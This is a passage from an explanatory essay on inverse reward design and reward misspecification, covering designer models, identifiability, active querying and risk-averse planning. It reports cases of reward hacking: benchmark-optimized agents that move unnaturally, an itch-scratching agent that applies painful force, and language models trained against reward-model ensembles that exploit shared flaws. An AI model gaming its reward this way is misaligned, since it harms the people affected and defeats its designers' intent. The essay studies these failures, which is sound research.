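This evidence gives weaker support to the assumption about the training environment. The program picked a new layout at random each time a participant trained an agent. A third of the layouts had food and water in opposite corners, and everyone had to train at least three agents, so each person had at least a 70% chance of seeing this difficult arrangement. So many of the failures probably occurred in layouts that the designer had tried. An IRD agent with an accurate record of those trials would wrongly trust the reward in those layouts.

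The choice set also looks wrong. Participants could have entered any four numbers, but they tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. A designer model that sums over every reward the software allows treats thousands of options they never considered as rejected. A log of the rewards they tried would give a more accurate choice set.

People watched what one particular algorithm did with each reward, rather than foreseeing what the reward would do. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One person's early attempt scored 138,092 with a common algorithm, while the reward they submitted scored 1,031.

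In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Whether a reward works can depend on the learner as much as on the task, so an IRD agent should simulate the learner that Alice used.

Suppose that on the two-route map Alice could write a lava penalty after all, but her learning algorithm never discovers the short route. Rob then takes the long route in training whether or not she includes the penalty, so leaving it out gives no evidence about lava, and the probability of −10 should stay at 50%. If Rob wrongly assumes that she was testing an ideal planner, he concludes that she watched him cross lava and was satisfied, and the probability falls to 0.1% again.

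The study's strongest evidence is against the assumption of independent errors. Of the participants, 83% chose reward values by judging how good it is to be in each state, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave +0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty because that is better than being both. The best policy under this person's reward is to stand by the water and drink forever.

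The designer model can't easily account for this. If a good reward earns 20 more time steps without hunger than a bad one, then at $\beta = 1$ the modeled designer is nearly 500 million times more likely to choose the good one. A much lower $\beta$ would allow for the mistake, but it would treat the mistake as random even though most people made it for the same reason.

A better model might recover much of what these designers meant. The participant whose creature drank forever still gave the highest number to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest to being both. Those numbers are useful as ratings of states, but IRD considers only the behaviour they produce. Booth and colleagues suggest studying such systematic errors and building them into methods like IRD. That would give the agent another hand-made input, but researchers can test this one by watching people.

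The evidence is limited to one small task with a known measure of success. It supports the basic idea that rewards are fallible evidence of what the designer wants, but it contradicts several details of how the 2017 model interprets them.

### When a language model writes the reward

Increasingly, the designer is an AI system rather than a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes rewards as computer code, trains an agent on each, and uses the results to revise the code. In one round of a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced an agent that never succeeded. The system kept the best reward and prompted the model to improve it.

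This suits IRD because the system can log every reward it tried, along with the training environment and the learning algorithm, so nobody has to guess at them. Most of the rewards are also weighted sums, the form that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed.

But the selection process also has a systematic error, because many of these systems choose whichever reward scores best on a benchmark. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine to be moving unnaturally. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper. Few people would dispute a second case, in which an agent trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

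An IRD agent that treats this process as a highly reliable designer would infer that the patient wanted the force. But the process is reliable only at finding rewards that satisfy the benchmark. To avoid this mistake, the agent would need to model the benchmark as another specified reward, written by someone with their own intention.

Another option is to change what people have to write. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) guide non-experts from a task description to a set of measurable outcomes, then fit the weights to their choices between pairs of trajectories. The person never has to work out how numbers add up over time, which was the main difficulty for participants in Booth and colleagues' study. Each question also has a choice set of exactly two trajectories, which the agent knows because it picked them.

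## What the evidence cannot settle and the prior decides

Even if Alice's list of features is complete and Rob has an accurate model of how she writes rewards, the reward she writes leaves some questions about her intended reward open, and Rob has only his prior to answer them. An intended reward is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence could single it out. Intended rewards are rarely identifiable from written rewards.

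### Which rewards stay tied

Dividing the designer model through by its numerator gives

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{1}{\sum_{v \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top [\tilde\phi(v) - \tilde\phi(\tilde w)]\big)}.$$

The intended weights $w$ now appear only next to differences between behaviours that Alice could have produced in training. If two candidates $w$ and $w'$ put the same gaps between all her options, they give her choice the same probability, so

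$$\frac{P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)}{P(w' \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)} = \frac{P(w)}{P(w')}.$$

Reading her reward doesn't change Rob's odds between the two, and neither would reading a thousand more rewards she wrote for that environment.

Adding a constant to every path's total leaves the gaps between paths unchanged. So does changing the weight of an unseen feature, such as lava on a lava-free map. But adding a constant to every step changes the gaps when routes vary in length. Adding 2 per step turns a penalty of 1 into a reward of 1 and makes the seven-step route better than the four-step one, so Alice's choice on the two-route map would be evidence against that reward. If every training run lasted exactly ten steps, though, Rob couldn't tell whether she wanted him to hurry.

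A designer's choice of reward can be almost equally likely under different true rewards. Suppose Alice trains Rob on the two-route map and gives lava −10, so he goes around it. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of this choice is 99.91% if lava is worth −10 to her, and almost exactly 100% if it is worth −20. Her choice is therefore good evidence that crossing lava is worse than three extra steps, but not of how much worse. If she never made mistakes, the two probabilities would be equal, because a flawless designer's choice depends only on which option she likes best.

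### Harmless ties and dangerous ones

A tie matters only if the tied rewards lead to different results in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this by grouping the rewards that a given kind of evidence cannot distinguish, then checking whether every reward in a group leads to the same result in the intended use.

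For a person whose better actions are exponentially likelier, they prove that unlimited demonstrations leave exactly two kinds of difference undetermined:

- **Potential shaping.** Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A robot then gains a bonus for stepping onto a bridge and loses it again on stepping off, so the additions cancel along the way.
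- **Redistribution.** Move reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Results that never happen can have any reward at all.

Both are harmless in the environment where the agent learned the reward, since the tied rewards all rank the policies in the same order there, but they may not be harmless in a new environment.

| How the tied rewards differ | New dynamics, same discount factor | Same dynamics, new discount factor |
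|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Can change the best behaviour |
| Redistribution | Can change the best behaviour | Harmless |

The lava example is a case where misspecification moves elsewhere. The robot cannot step in lava on a map that has none, so every possible reward for lava leads to the same behavior there. IRD leaves these rewards tied because its model of the designer also compares only what happens in training.

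The near-tie between −10 and −20 is dangerous too. Suppose Rob reaches a new map where the short route still has four steps and one lava cell, but the long route has 17 steps. If lava is worth −10, he should cross it, for a total of −14 against −17. If lava is worth −20, crossing would total −24, so he should take the long route.

Skalse and Abate show that if the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, then whatever the person did, some of the rewards that explain her behaviour are as far apart as their measure allows. A better algorithm can't fix this, because anything an agent computes from the evidence has the same ambiguity. However, the result concerns the most extreme pair of those rewards, and a sensible prior may give such rewards very little probability.

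### Planning for the average means planning with the mean

When rewards are weighted sums, the average reward of a path over all the candidates is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top \phi(\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top \phi(\xi).$$

An agent that maximises average reward therefore acts as if it were certain that the mean weights are correct.

On the two-route map, if the mean lava weight is $m$, the short route is worth $-4 + m$ and the long one is worth −7, so Rob crosses the lava whenever $m$ is above −3. If his training map had no lava, $m$ comes entirely from the prior.

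| Prior on the lava weight | Mean | Short route | Long route | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each on −10, 0 and +10 | 0 | −4 | −7 | Crosses the lava |
| Half on −1,000, half on +1,000 | 0 | −4 | −7 | Crosses the lava |
| Half on −10, half on 0 | −5 | −9 | −7 | Goes round |
| 1% on −1,000, 99% on 0 | −10 | −14 | −7 | Goes round |

In the second row, Rob believes there is a 50% chance of disaster but walks in anyway because he sees an equal chance of something wonderful. Hadfield-Menell accepted this on AXRP, saying that an agent that plans for the average will not act much differently from one that follows the written reward literally. As far as the agent knows, the strange terrain could be lava or a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold.

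He also said the researchers had used a Gaussian prior, which is symmetric, out of laziness. Making extreme values more likely in both directions wouldn't help, because the mean would stay the same. The prior would need a long tail on the bad side only, as in the last row of the table. He preferred worst-case planning partly because no one has to specify that tail.

The objection is probably strongest when the agent meets a feature it never saw in training, such as lava. If the planner maximizes average reward over the posterior, a hand-written prior completely determines whether it crosses the lava, and training cannot reveal a mistake in that prior. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked that Bayesian inference can normally recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two. It can't for an unseen feature, because the agent has to act before it gets any evidence about that feature.

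In IRD's defence, a useful prior may be much easier to write than a complete reward. Alice could give every unfamiliar kind of terrain a mean weight of −5, and Rob would avoid lava even if she had never thought of it. He would also take up to four extra steps to avoid a harmless puddle if he had never seen one. She would notice that quickly, but she wouldn't notice a mean set too high until Rob met something dangerous.

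Better priors could also come from data. For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell suggested fitting the prior to data about them. He also mentioned Rohin Shah's work, which assumes that people have arranged the world to suit themselves before the agent starts. For example, if all the footpaths on a hillside bend round the lava, that is some evidence that people don't want to walk through it. He said much of the research lacked a rigorous way to develop general priors.

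### What a person wants and how she errs

There are more ties if Rob has to learn how Alice makes mistakes as well as what she wants. Skalse and Abate describe Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) analysis of an agent that learns a person's reward and a model of her behaviour from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some useless explanations always fit the data, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out.

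Suppose Rob watches Alice take the short route across the lava. He could explain this in several ways:

- She wants to arrive quickly, doesn't mind lava, and chose well.
- She wants to arrive late and avoid lava, and always does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing at all and walks that way out of habit.
- She hates lava but wasn't looking.

These explanations fit her walk equally well, but Rob would act very differently depending on which he accepted. He can't determine which is right by watching her for longer, because he can extend the explanation about habit, or the one about doing the opposite, to fit anything she does.

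One might hope that the true explanation is the simplest. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Alice's true reward $R$ and her true way of choosing $p$ together produce her behaviour $\pi$, so a program that describes them also gives a description of $\pi$, apart from a few extra lines:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

The explanation that she wants nothing and simply does $\pi$ needs little more than a description of $\pi$ itself:

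$$K(\text{habit}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

So the useless explanation is never much longer than the true one. It may be much shorter, since the true one has to describe human wants and failings separately.

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion about missing features. When a person does something that makes no sense to an agent, she may be making a mistake, or she may care about something the agent doesn't represent, and observation can't always settle which. Suppose the agent finds a pattern of brain activity that predicts what she will do next. The pattern might be her looking forward to ice cream, or it might trigger a tic she wants to be rid of. To tell these apart, the agent needs a normative assumption about what counts as wanting something rather than merely doing it. The robot arm that inferred a low $\beta$ faced the same difficulty.

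### When the behaviour is writing a reward

Writing a reward is also behaviour, so the problem carries over to IRD if the agent has to learn the designer model from what Alice writes. In that model $\beta$ and $w$ appear only as a product, which means that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \beta) = P(\tilde w \mid -w, -\beta).$$

A designer who reliably picks good rewards for $w$ writes the same reward function as one who reliably picks terrible rewards for $-w$. At $\beta = 0$, every $w$ fits that reward function equally well. Nothing the designer writes can exclude these possibilities, so IRD excludes them in advance by assuming a positive $\beta$.

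This is another hand-made assumption, but a mild one. The agent assumes that Alice is trying to write a reward that works, which is true of almost every designer and much easier to get right than the value of lava. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore shows only that the agent needs some assumption about its designer, which both sides already accept, not that the assumption has to be elaborate or fragile.

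Ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. In Booth and colleagues' study, one participant wrote a reward that made the simulated creature drink forever. Someone who wanted that behavior could have written the same four numbers. The researchers knew it was a mistake only because they had set the task.

Hadfield-Menell saw the regress here too. He said that if a person and an agent agree on a code, she can use it to tell the agent as much as she likes about what she wants. But if they understand the code differently, the agent might even minimise what she values. The problem of specifying preferences then becomes a "preference specification specification problem". An agent learns less from a person who simply does the task, but this approach is more robust because it assumes only that people tend to do what they want.

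A literal agent treats a written reward as a code that both sides understand perfectly, while IRD treats it more like a demonstration of behaviour that worked in training.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

If two rewards are tied, the agent can look for evidence that separates them. Mindermann and colleagues' Active Inverse Reward Design does this by replacing the single written reward with a series of questions. Each question asks Alice which reward function on a short list would work best in the training environment. The agent then updates its beliefs as in IRD, using the list as her choice set. As long as she reads the whole list, the agent also doesn't have to guess which options she considered.

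In the flight example, Alice's final reward showed only that the $7 nonstop flight was the best one available. If the agent already knows that she dislikes stops, it can offer her two rewards that give no weight to stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the $8 one, so the agent learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Because neither reward leads to the best flight, she has to compare flights she would otherwise have had no reason to consider.

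With five possible rewards and a designer who never errs, ordinary IRD identifies only the best one, so it has five possible results. Asking the designer to compare rewards in pairs can rank all five, and there are 120 possible rankings.

To pick a question, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

$$\text{information gain} = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid w]\big],$$

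where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. The subtraction removes any uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew what Alice wanted, so it won't waste time on questions she would answer at random.

Suppose Rob thinks Alice's true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and takes $\beta$ to be 1. He could ask her to choose between a reward that ignores lava and one that gives it −10. On a lava-free map, both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so she is equally likely to choose either, whatever her true weight, and he expects to learn 1 − 1 = 0 bits. On the two-route map, her answer has 0.933 bits of entropy, of which 0.095 would remain if he knew her true weight. He therefore expects to learn about 0.84 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify it.

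These questions can settle how Alice ranks the things that occur in her training environment, but not how she values a feature that never varied there. They worked for overnight flights because the training set included some.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, an agent chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it moved around a grid with 20 objects, where it was best to approach the hot ones and avoid the cold ones. The agent took direction from a simulated designer in one training environment, then planned with the mean of its posterior in many new ones.

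Even randomly chosen questions with few options did better than full IRD after as few as five answers, although questions with more options were more informative as the first question. Choosing questions for their information gain did much better still. A quick method that built each question one option at a time did as well as a search through 10,000 random questions.

In another version, the designer set the weights of a few features while the agent held the rest fixed. This might be easier for a person, who could move a slider and watch the behaviour change. The agent could also infer a true reward containing hundreds of interactions between features by asking only about simple weighted sums.

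These are good results, but the simulated designer chose her answers using the same designer model that the agent assumed. The results show that the questions resolve ties when that model is right. If real designers make systematic errors, more questions could make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

### One reward per environment

Changing the environment can distinguish between reward functions that no question about a single environment can tell apart. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described work with Ellis Ratner and others in which a designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the agent combines them. He called it a divide-and-conquer approach, which makes the designer's job easier because she has to consider only one environment at a time.

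If she writes the rewards independently, the agent can multiply their probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_n) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

With several environments, two candidate rewards stay completely tied only if they are tied in each one. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that combining environments reduces the ambiguity of rewards inferred from demonstrations.

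The near-tie between −10 and −20 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Alice also writes a reward for the map with the 17-step detour, and can send Rob either through the lava or round it. The probability that she sends him through is about 95% if lava is worth −10 to her, and about 0.09% if it is worth −20. So if she sends him through, the odds in favour of −10 rise from even to about 1,000 to one.

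Somebody still has to include lava in one of the environments. If Alice realises that something is missing from her training ground, she can add it, as Hadfield-Menell recommended, but that doesn't help with things she never thinks of. She might do better to collect a wide variety of maps without checking what is on them. If she then saw Rob heading for lava on one of them, she would know what to do. She would only have to recognise the problem, which is considerably easier than foreseeing it.

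### How many bits a safe reward must carry

All these methods add information, which raises the question of how much would be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy published in March 2026, gives the minimum described earlier: roughly, the bits needed to identify one safe outcome, times the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify. Besides treating the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from one distribution, the theorem rests on these assumptions:

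- The agent knows how its environment works and finds the best possible policy for one fixed reward.
- Rewards depend only on the outcome, whatever the agent did to bring it about.
- Knowing what the agent could bring about tells nobody which of those outcomes are good.
- Once the true reward is given, the written reward contains no further information about the agent's environment.

The last assumption fits poorly if the agent will work in an environment very similar to its training environment, since the designer wrote the reward with that kind of environment in mind. The theorem is more relevant to a capable agent that can reach situations the designer never imagined.

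In the paper's simplest case, outcomes are either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent must achieve an average reward of 0.9. One safe outcome then requires about 17.5 bits of information. The theorem multiplies this by a million, giving 17.5 million bits, or about 2 megabytes, which is no obstacle. If only one outcome in a trillion is attainable, the minimum is about 2 terabytes. So how much the theorem matters in practice depends heavily on quantities that are very hard to estimate for a real agent.

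For the dispute about IRD, the proof is as interesting as the result. It starts with what the paper calls a coherent reward, which equals the average true reward given that reward. It then extends the result to any written reward $\hat r$ by replacing it with

$$\hat r'(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(o) \mid \hat r\big],$$

the average true reward of each outcome $o$, given what the designer wrote. This new reward is coherent. An agent that maximises it does at least as well on average as one that maximises $\hat r$. And since the agent can calculate it from $\hat r$, it carries no more information about what the designer wants. Any minimum that applies to $\hat r'$ therefore applies to $\hat r$ as well.

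An agent that maximises $\hat r'$ is in effect a perfect IRD agent that plans for the average. Its prior and designer model are correct, yet it needs just as many bits. The catastrophe in the theorem comes from having too little information, so improving the designer model would not prevent it. In the original objection, the failure comes instead from errors in the hand-made inputs.

Even this agent overlooks some evidence. The paper counts performance as catastrophic only below a threshold that the best uninformed policy would meet on average. Its example of such a policy is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A capable agent knows what would happen if it did the same, and could infer, without hearing anything from its designer, that such outcomes are probably tolerable. The theorem leaves out this inference because it fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.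 Shah's idea of learning from how people have already arranged the world uses similar evidence.

### What learning after deployment might change

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests relaxing that restriction by updating the reward while the agent works. The designer could give feedback on what she sees, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about her wishes from the environment.

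In the simplest case, the designer could reduce the minimum from 17.5 million bits to 17.5 by waiting until the agent knows which outcomes are attainable. She would then only have to help it find one safe outcome among them. The factor of a million arises because she otherwise has to provide for outcomes before anyone knows which are attainable.

A person could hardly be that efficient. If Alice can only judge one outcome at a time, and one in a million is safe, she would on average have to reject almost a million before approving one. The search would be much shorter if the agent began with outcomes close to what would happen without it, since these are more likely to be tolerable. The paper proves nothing about this setting and leaves open when continual updating would avert a catastrophe. Rob would also have to ask about the lava before stepping into it, because feedback can't prevent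 harm that has already happened.

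## Whether caution under uncertainty makes the agent safer

Much of the case against IRD is that its posterior may be wrong. Defenders can reply that the posterior only has to be wide enough to include the possibility that unfamiliar things are bad, because a cautious planner will then avoid whatever the designer never considered.

The two-route example supports them. After training on a map without lava, Rob puts two thirds of his probability on wrong lava weights, yet a worst-case planner still takes the long route. It would do so even if the true weight had a probability of only 1%, as long as the planner considered it. The planner doesn't even need to consider the exact true weight. The short route is worse than the long one whenever lava is worth less than −3, so considering −5 would protect Rob as well as considering −10. A prior that includes one sufficiently bad value for lava is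 much easier to write than one with the right average, which an agent that plans for the average needs.

### Two ways to take the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two versions of risk-averse planning. In both, the agent draws a set $W$ of candidate weights from its posterior. The whole-path rule scores each path by whichever candidate gives it the lowest total:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w^\top \phi(\xi).$$

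The per-step rule takes the lowest value separately at every state $s_t$ along the path:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w^\top \phi(s_t).$$

Suppose the four-step route crosses one cell of lava and one of hot ash, both new to Rob and each truly worth −10. He has drawn only two candidates. One gives lava −10 and ash +10, and the other reverses these values. Under either candidate the two cells cancel out and the route totals −4, so under the whole-path rule Rob chooses it over the long route at −7. The per-step rule uses −10 for lava from one candidate and −10 for ash from the other. The short route then totals −24, so Rob takes the long one.

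In the 2017 comparison, the choice between the per-step and whole-path rules made the biggest difference of anything the researchers varied, and the per-step rule was substantially more robust. They suspect sampling is the reason, because the per-step rule needs only one bad sample for each terrain, while the whole-path rule needs a single sample that is bad for every terrain. Suppose ten terrains are new, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of being worth −10 in any sample. With 20 samples, there is a 99.7% chance that every terrain gets −10 at least once, but only about a 0.03% chance that some sample gives −10 to all ten.

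The per-step rule can also guard against combinations that no candidate contains. If Rob knew that either lava or ash was worth −10 and the other +10, the route across both would total −4 either way, but the rule would score it −24 because it would count both as −10.

Both rules depend on how many samples the agent draws, so whoever sets that number also decides how cautious the agent will be. If the true lava weight has a probability of 1%, 20 samples will miss it about 82% of the time. A Gaussian prior has no lowest value, so more samples always mean more caution. For a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest of 10 samples averages about −1.5, and the lowest of 1,000 about −3.2.

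### Caution needs a reference point

A worst-case planner compares total rewards across candidate reward functions, but these totals have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every path under one candidate doesn't affect the inference, but it can change what Rob does. If we add 20 to both routes under the candidate that gives lava −10, the short route scores +6, −4 and +6 under the three candidates, and the long route scores +13, −7 and −7. The short route's worst score is now −4 and the long route's is −7, so Rob crosses the lava.

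Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to work out why. His sampling method had given the candidate reward functions arbitrary constants, which often decided which candidate counted as the worst. The remedy was to choose a reference point to which all the candidates assign the same value.

The choice of reference point can decide the outcome. The next table shows the original scores, without the added 20, with each route as the reference point for the other.

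| Reference point | Route compared with it | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Worst case | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | Short | −7 | +3 | +13 | −7 | Goes round |
| Short route | Long | +7 | −3 | −13 | −13 | Crosses the lava |

Rob's beliefs are the same in both rows. Whichever route is the reference always scores 0, so it becomes his default, and he leaves it only if the other route is at least as good under every candidate.

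Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** All candidates give the agent's starting state the same value, so it tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **Training behaviour.** All candidates give the same value to the average features the agent would have met by following the specified reward in training. When uncertain, it tries to reproduce those features.
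- **The other available paths.** The agent subtracts a constant that reflects how much reward each candidate makes available on the map:

$$c(w) = \log \int \exp\!\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi.$$

In the two-route example, the first two reference points contain no lava, so the order of the worst cases stays the same and Rob goes round. If the reference point is instead the other available paths, Rob goes through the lava. With only two routes on the map, the short route's worst case is then about −7 and the long route's is about −13, because a missed opportunity counts as a loss. Going round forfeits 13 units if lava is wonderful, while crossing loses only 7 if it is terrible.

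Training behaviour worked best in the 2017 comparison. The researchers think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the agent could usually find a path like those it already knew. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

Hadfield-Menell drew the general lesson on AXRP that if a designer wants the agent to do something different when it is uncertain, "you have to say what to do in that case". The agent can't work it out because it doesn't know what is good.

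### Whether a fallback is easier to write than a reward

The fallback is another hand-made input, so the objection applies to it too. But it compares well with a full reward on the three tests from earlier. It is easier to get right, because Alice only has to pick one acceptable way for Rob to behave instead of putting a value on everything he might meet. Mistakes are also easier to notice, since she can place a few strange objects on her test ground and watch what he does.

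The harm a bad fallback does depends on the machine. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a car on a railway crossing. Even in Lavaland, staying put can be the wrong default. Suppose somebody switches Rob on in the middle of a lava field and his starting cell is the reference point. Lava then counts as zero, and dirt could be worth anything from −10 to +10 relative to it, so he stays in the lava.

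Imitating training behaviour avoids that mistake, but it works only when a familiar option is available. Lava was rare on the Lavaland test maps, so Rob could usually go round it. If every route crosses something new, Rob can't use imitation to choose one. Still, the defenders of IRD seem right that many machines have a default that is safe in most circumstances, and that far fewer have a reward that is correct in most circumstances.

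### The price of avoiding everything new

A worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. If the unfamiliar cell on the short route were worth +10, Rob would give up 13 units on every trip and never learn the cell's value, because he never steps on it. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this.

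Whether an agent should avoid unfamiliar terrain depends on how often such terrain is harmful and how harmful it is. Suppose a detour lowers the agent's reward by 3, and unfamiliar terrain is worth 0 if harmless and −10 if harmful. The detour is then better on average when more than 30% of unfamiliar terrain is harmful. If harmful terrain is worth −1,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.3%, so caution can be worthwhile even when harm is rare.

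A less extreme form of caution is to maximise the average return over the worst 10% of the rewards the agent considers plausible. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agents learned from five short demonstrations in each of 100 random grid worlds, using three methods of computing the posterior over rewards. ValueWalk is slow but accurate enough that the researchers treated its posterior as the correct one. QVIRL and AVRIL are faster approximations. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of the best possible policy under the true reward.

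| Method | True return, average planning | True return, cautious planning | Worst 10%, average planning | Worst 10%, cautious planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

Caution made little difference for ValueWalk and QVIRL, which had good posteriors. Their improvements in the worst 10% were smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and QVIRL's true return fell by about 4 points. Caution raised AVRIL's true return by 59 points, even though AVRIL's posterior was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward in only 52% of states.

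The AVRIL result is good evidence for the defenders' reply, because caution made up for much of the damage from a wrong posterior. But the cautious AVRIL agent still earned only about half as much as the agents with better posteriors. The experiment also did not test most of the hand-made inputs, because the simulated expert chose better actions exponentially more often, as the model assumed, and the researchers supplied the prior.

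In the same experiment, a cautious agent would reject the policy that was best under the true reward. That policy averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases because it passed through states that the expert had never visited.

### When every candidate shares the error

Caution protects an agent only if at least one candidate recognises the danger. When Rob's sensors register lava as dirt, none of them does.

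Language-model researchers have met this problem on a larger scale. They often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can also combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, in the hope that at least one will give a bad answer a low score.

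In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes, varying only the random seeds for pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on human judgements. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar answers. On two of the tasks, models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, so there was plenty of disagreement for a cautious method to use.

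Eisenstein and colleagues also ran into the reference-point problem. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt $x$ determine only the difference between their scores, so a model can add any constant $C(x)$ to both. If the models in an ensemble have different constants, their lowest score is meaningless. To prevent this, the researchers added a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

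Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. Taking the lowest of the five scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and training for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. All the reward models in an ensemble tended to give high scores to outputs with these faults, so combining their scores didn't help.

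Shared errors can make it much more likely that several models all overrate the same bad answer. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating it. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases. If half of each model's errors come from a flaw in the data they all learned from, all five overrate it at least 5% of the time, and adding more models would barely lower that figure.

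Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles require. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share one network and differ only in their final layer, others that differ only in small trainable add-ons, and a method that averages the parameters of several models. The add-ons worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the add-on and averaging methods varied only the fine-tuning, which was the less effective kind of variation in their own tests.

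A wide posterior alone is not enough to protect an IRD agent, because a thousand candidate reward functions built from the same features and the same designer model can all be wrong about the same thing. A few candidates that rest on different assumptions would protect the agent better.

### Discounting rewards that are uncertain

Instead of planning for the worst case, an agent can reduce its estimate of an action's value when that estimate is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two signs of uncertainty: disagreement $\sigma_m$ among the agent's own value estimates, and disagreement $\sigma_h$ among people who rate the rewards. With the settings in the main experiments, the score of an action with average estimated value $\mu$ is

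$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}.$$

In a 10-by-10 grid, three trap cells paid a deceptive reward of +4 on every visit, and the goal paid +10. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times, while the discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer.

The agent may have achieved some of this by not finishing the task. A direct walk to the goal would earn about 8, but the discounting agent averaged 1.23 per episode. Singha attributes the low score to the agent's avoidance of the traps, but that can't explain why it earned so much less than a direct walk would.

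The method assumes that the error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty, so a large error always comes with high measured uncertainty. The experiment made this assumption easier to meet, because one of the three simulated raters gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere. In a smaller test, the agent visited the traps about 4 times without the raters' signal and 0 times with it, while an ordinary agent visited them about 16 times. Disagreement among the agent's own estimates therefore accounted for much of the reduction, but Singha warns that a set of estimates can reach "spurious agreement" on a deceptive reward.

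The formula's results also depend on where zero is set. Suppose one action is certainly worth −5 and another has an average value of −10, with uncertainties that add up to 4. The first scores −5 and the second scores −10/(1 + 4) = −2, so the agent prefers the second action, which is both worse on average and more uncertain. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the average value is positive, so someone has to choose the right zero point.

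### Planning against a whole set of rewards

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) develops a method that doesn't need a list of candidate rewards. It starts from a reference policy, which is existing behavior that people consider acceptable. The method allows the intended reward to be any function of states and actions that has a chosen correlation $\rho$ with the specified reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The agent then plans for the worst reward in this infinite set.

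They worked out what that worst reward is, which reduces the problem to maximising

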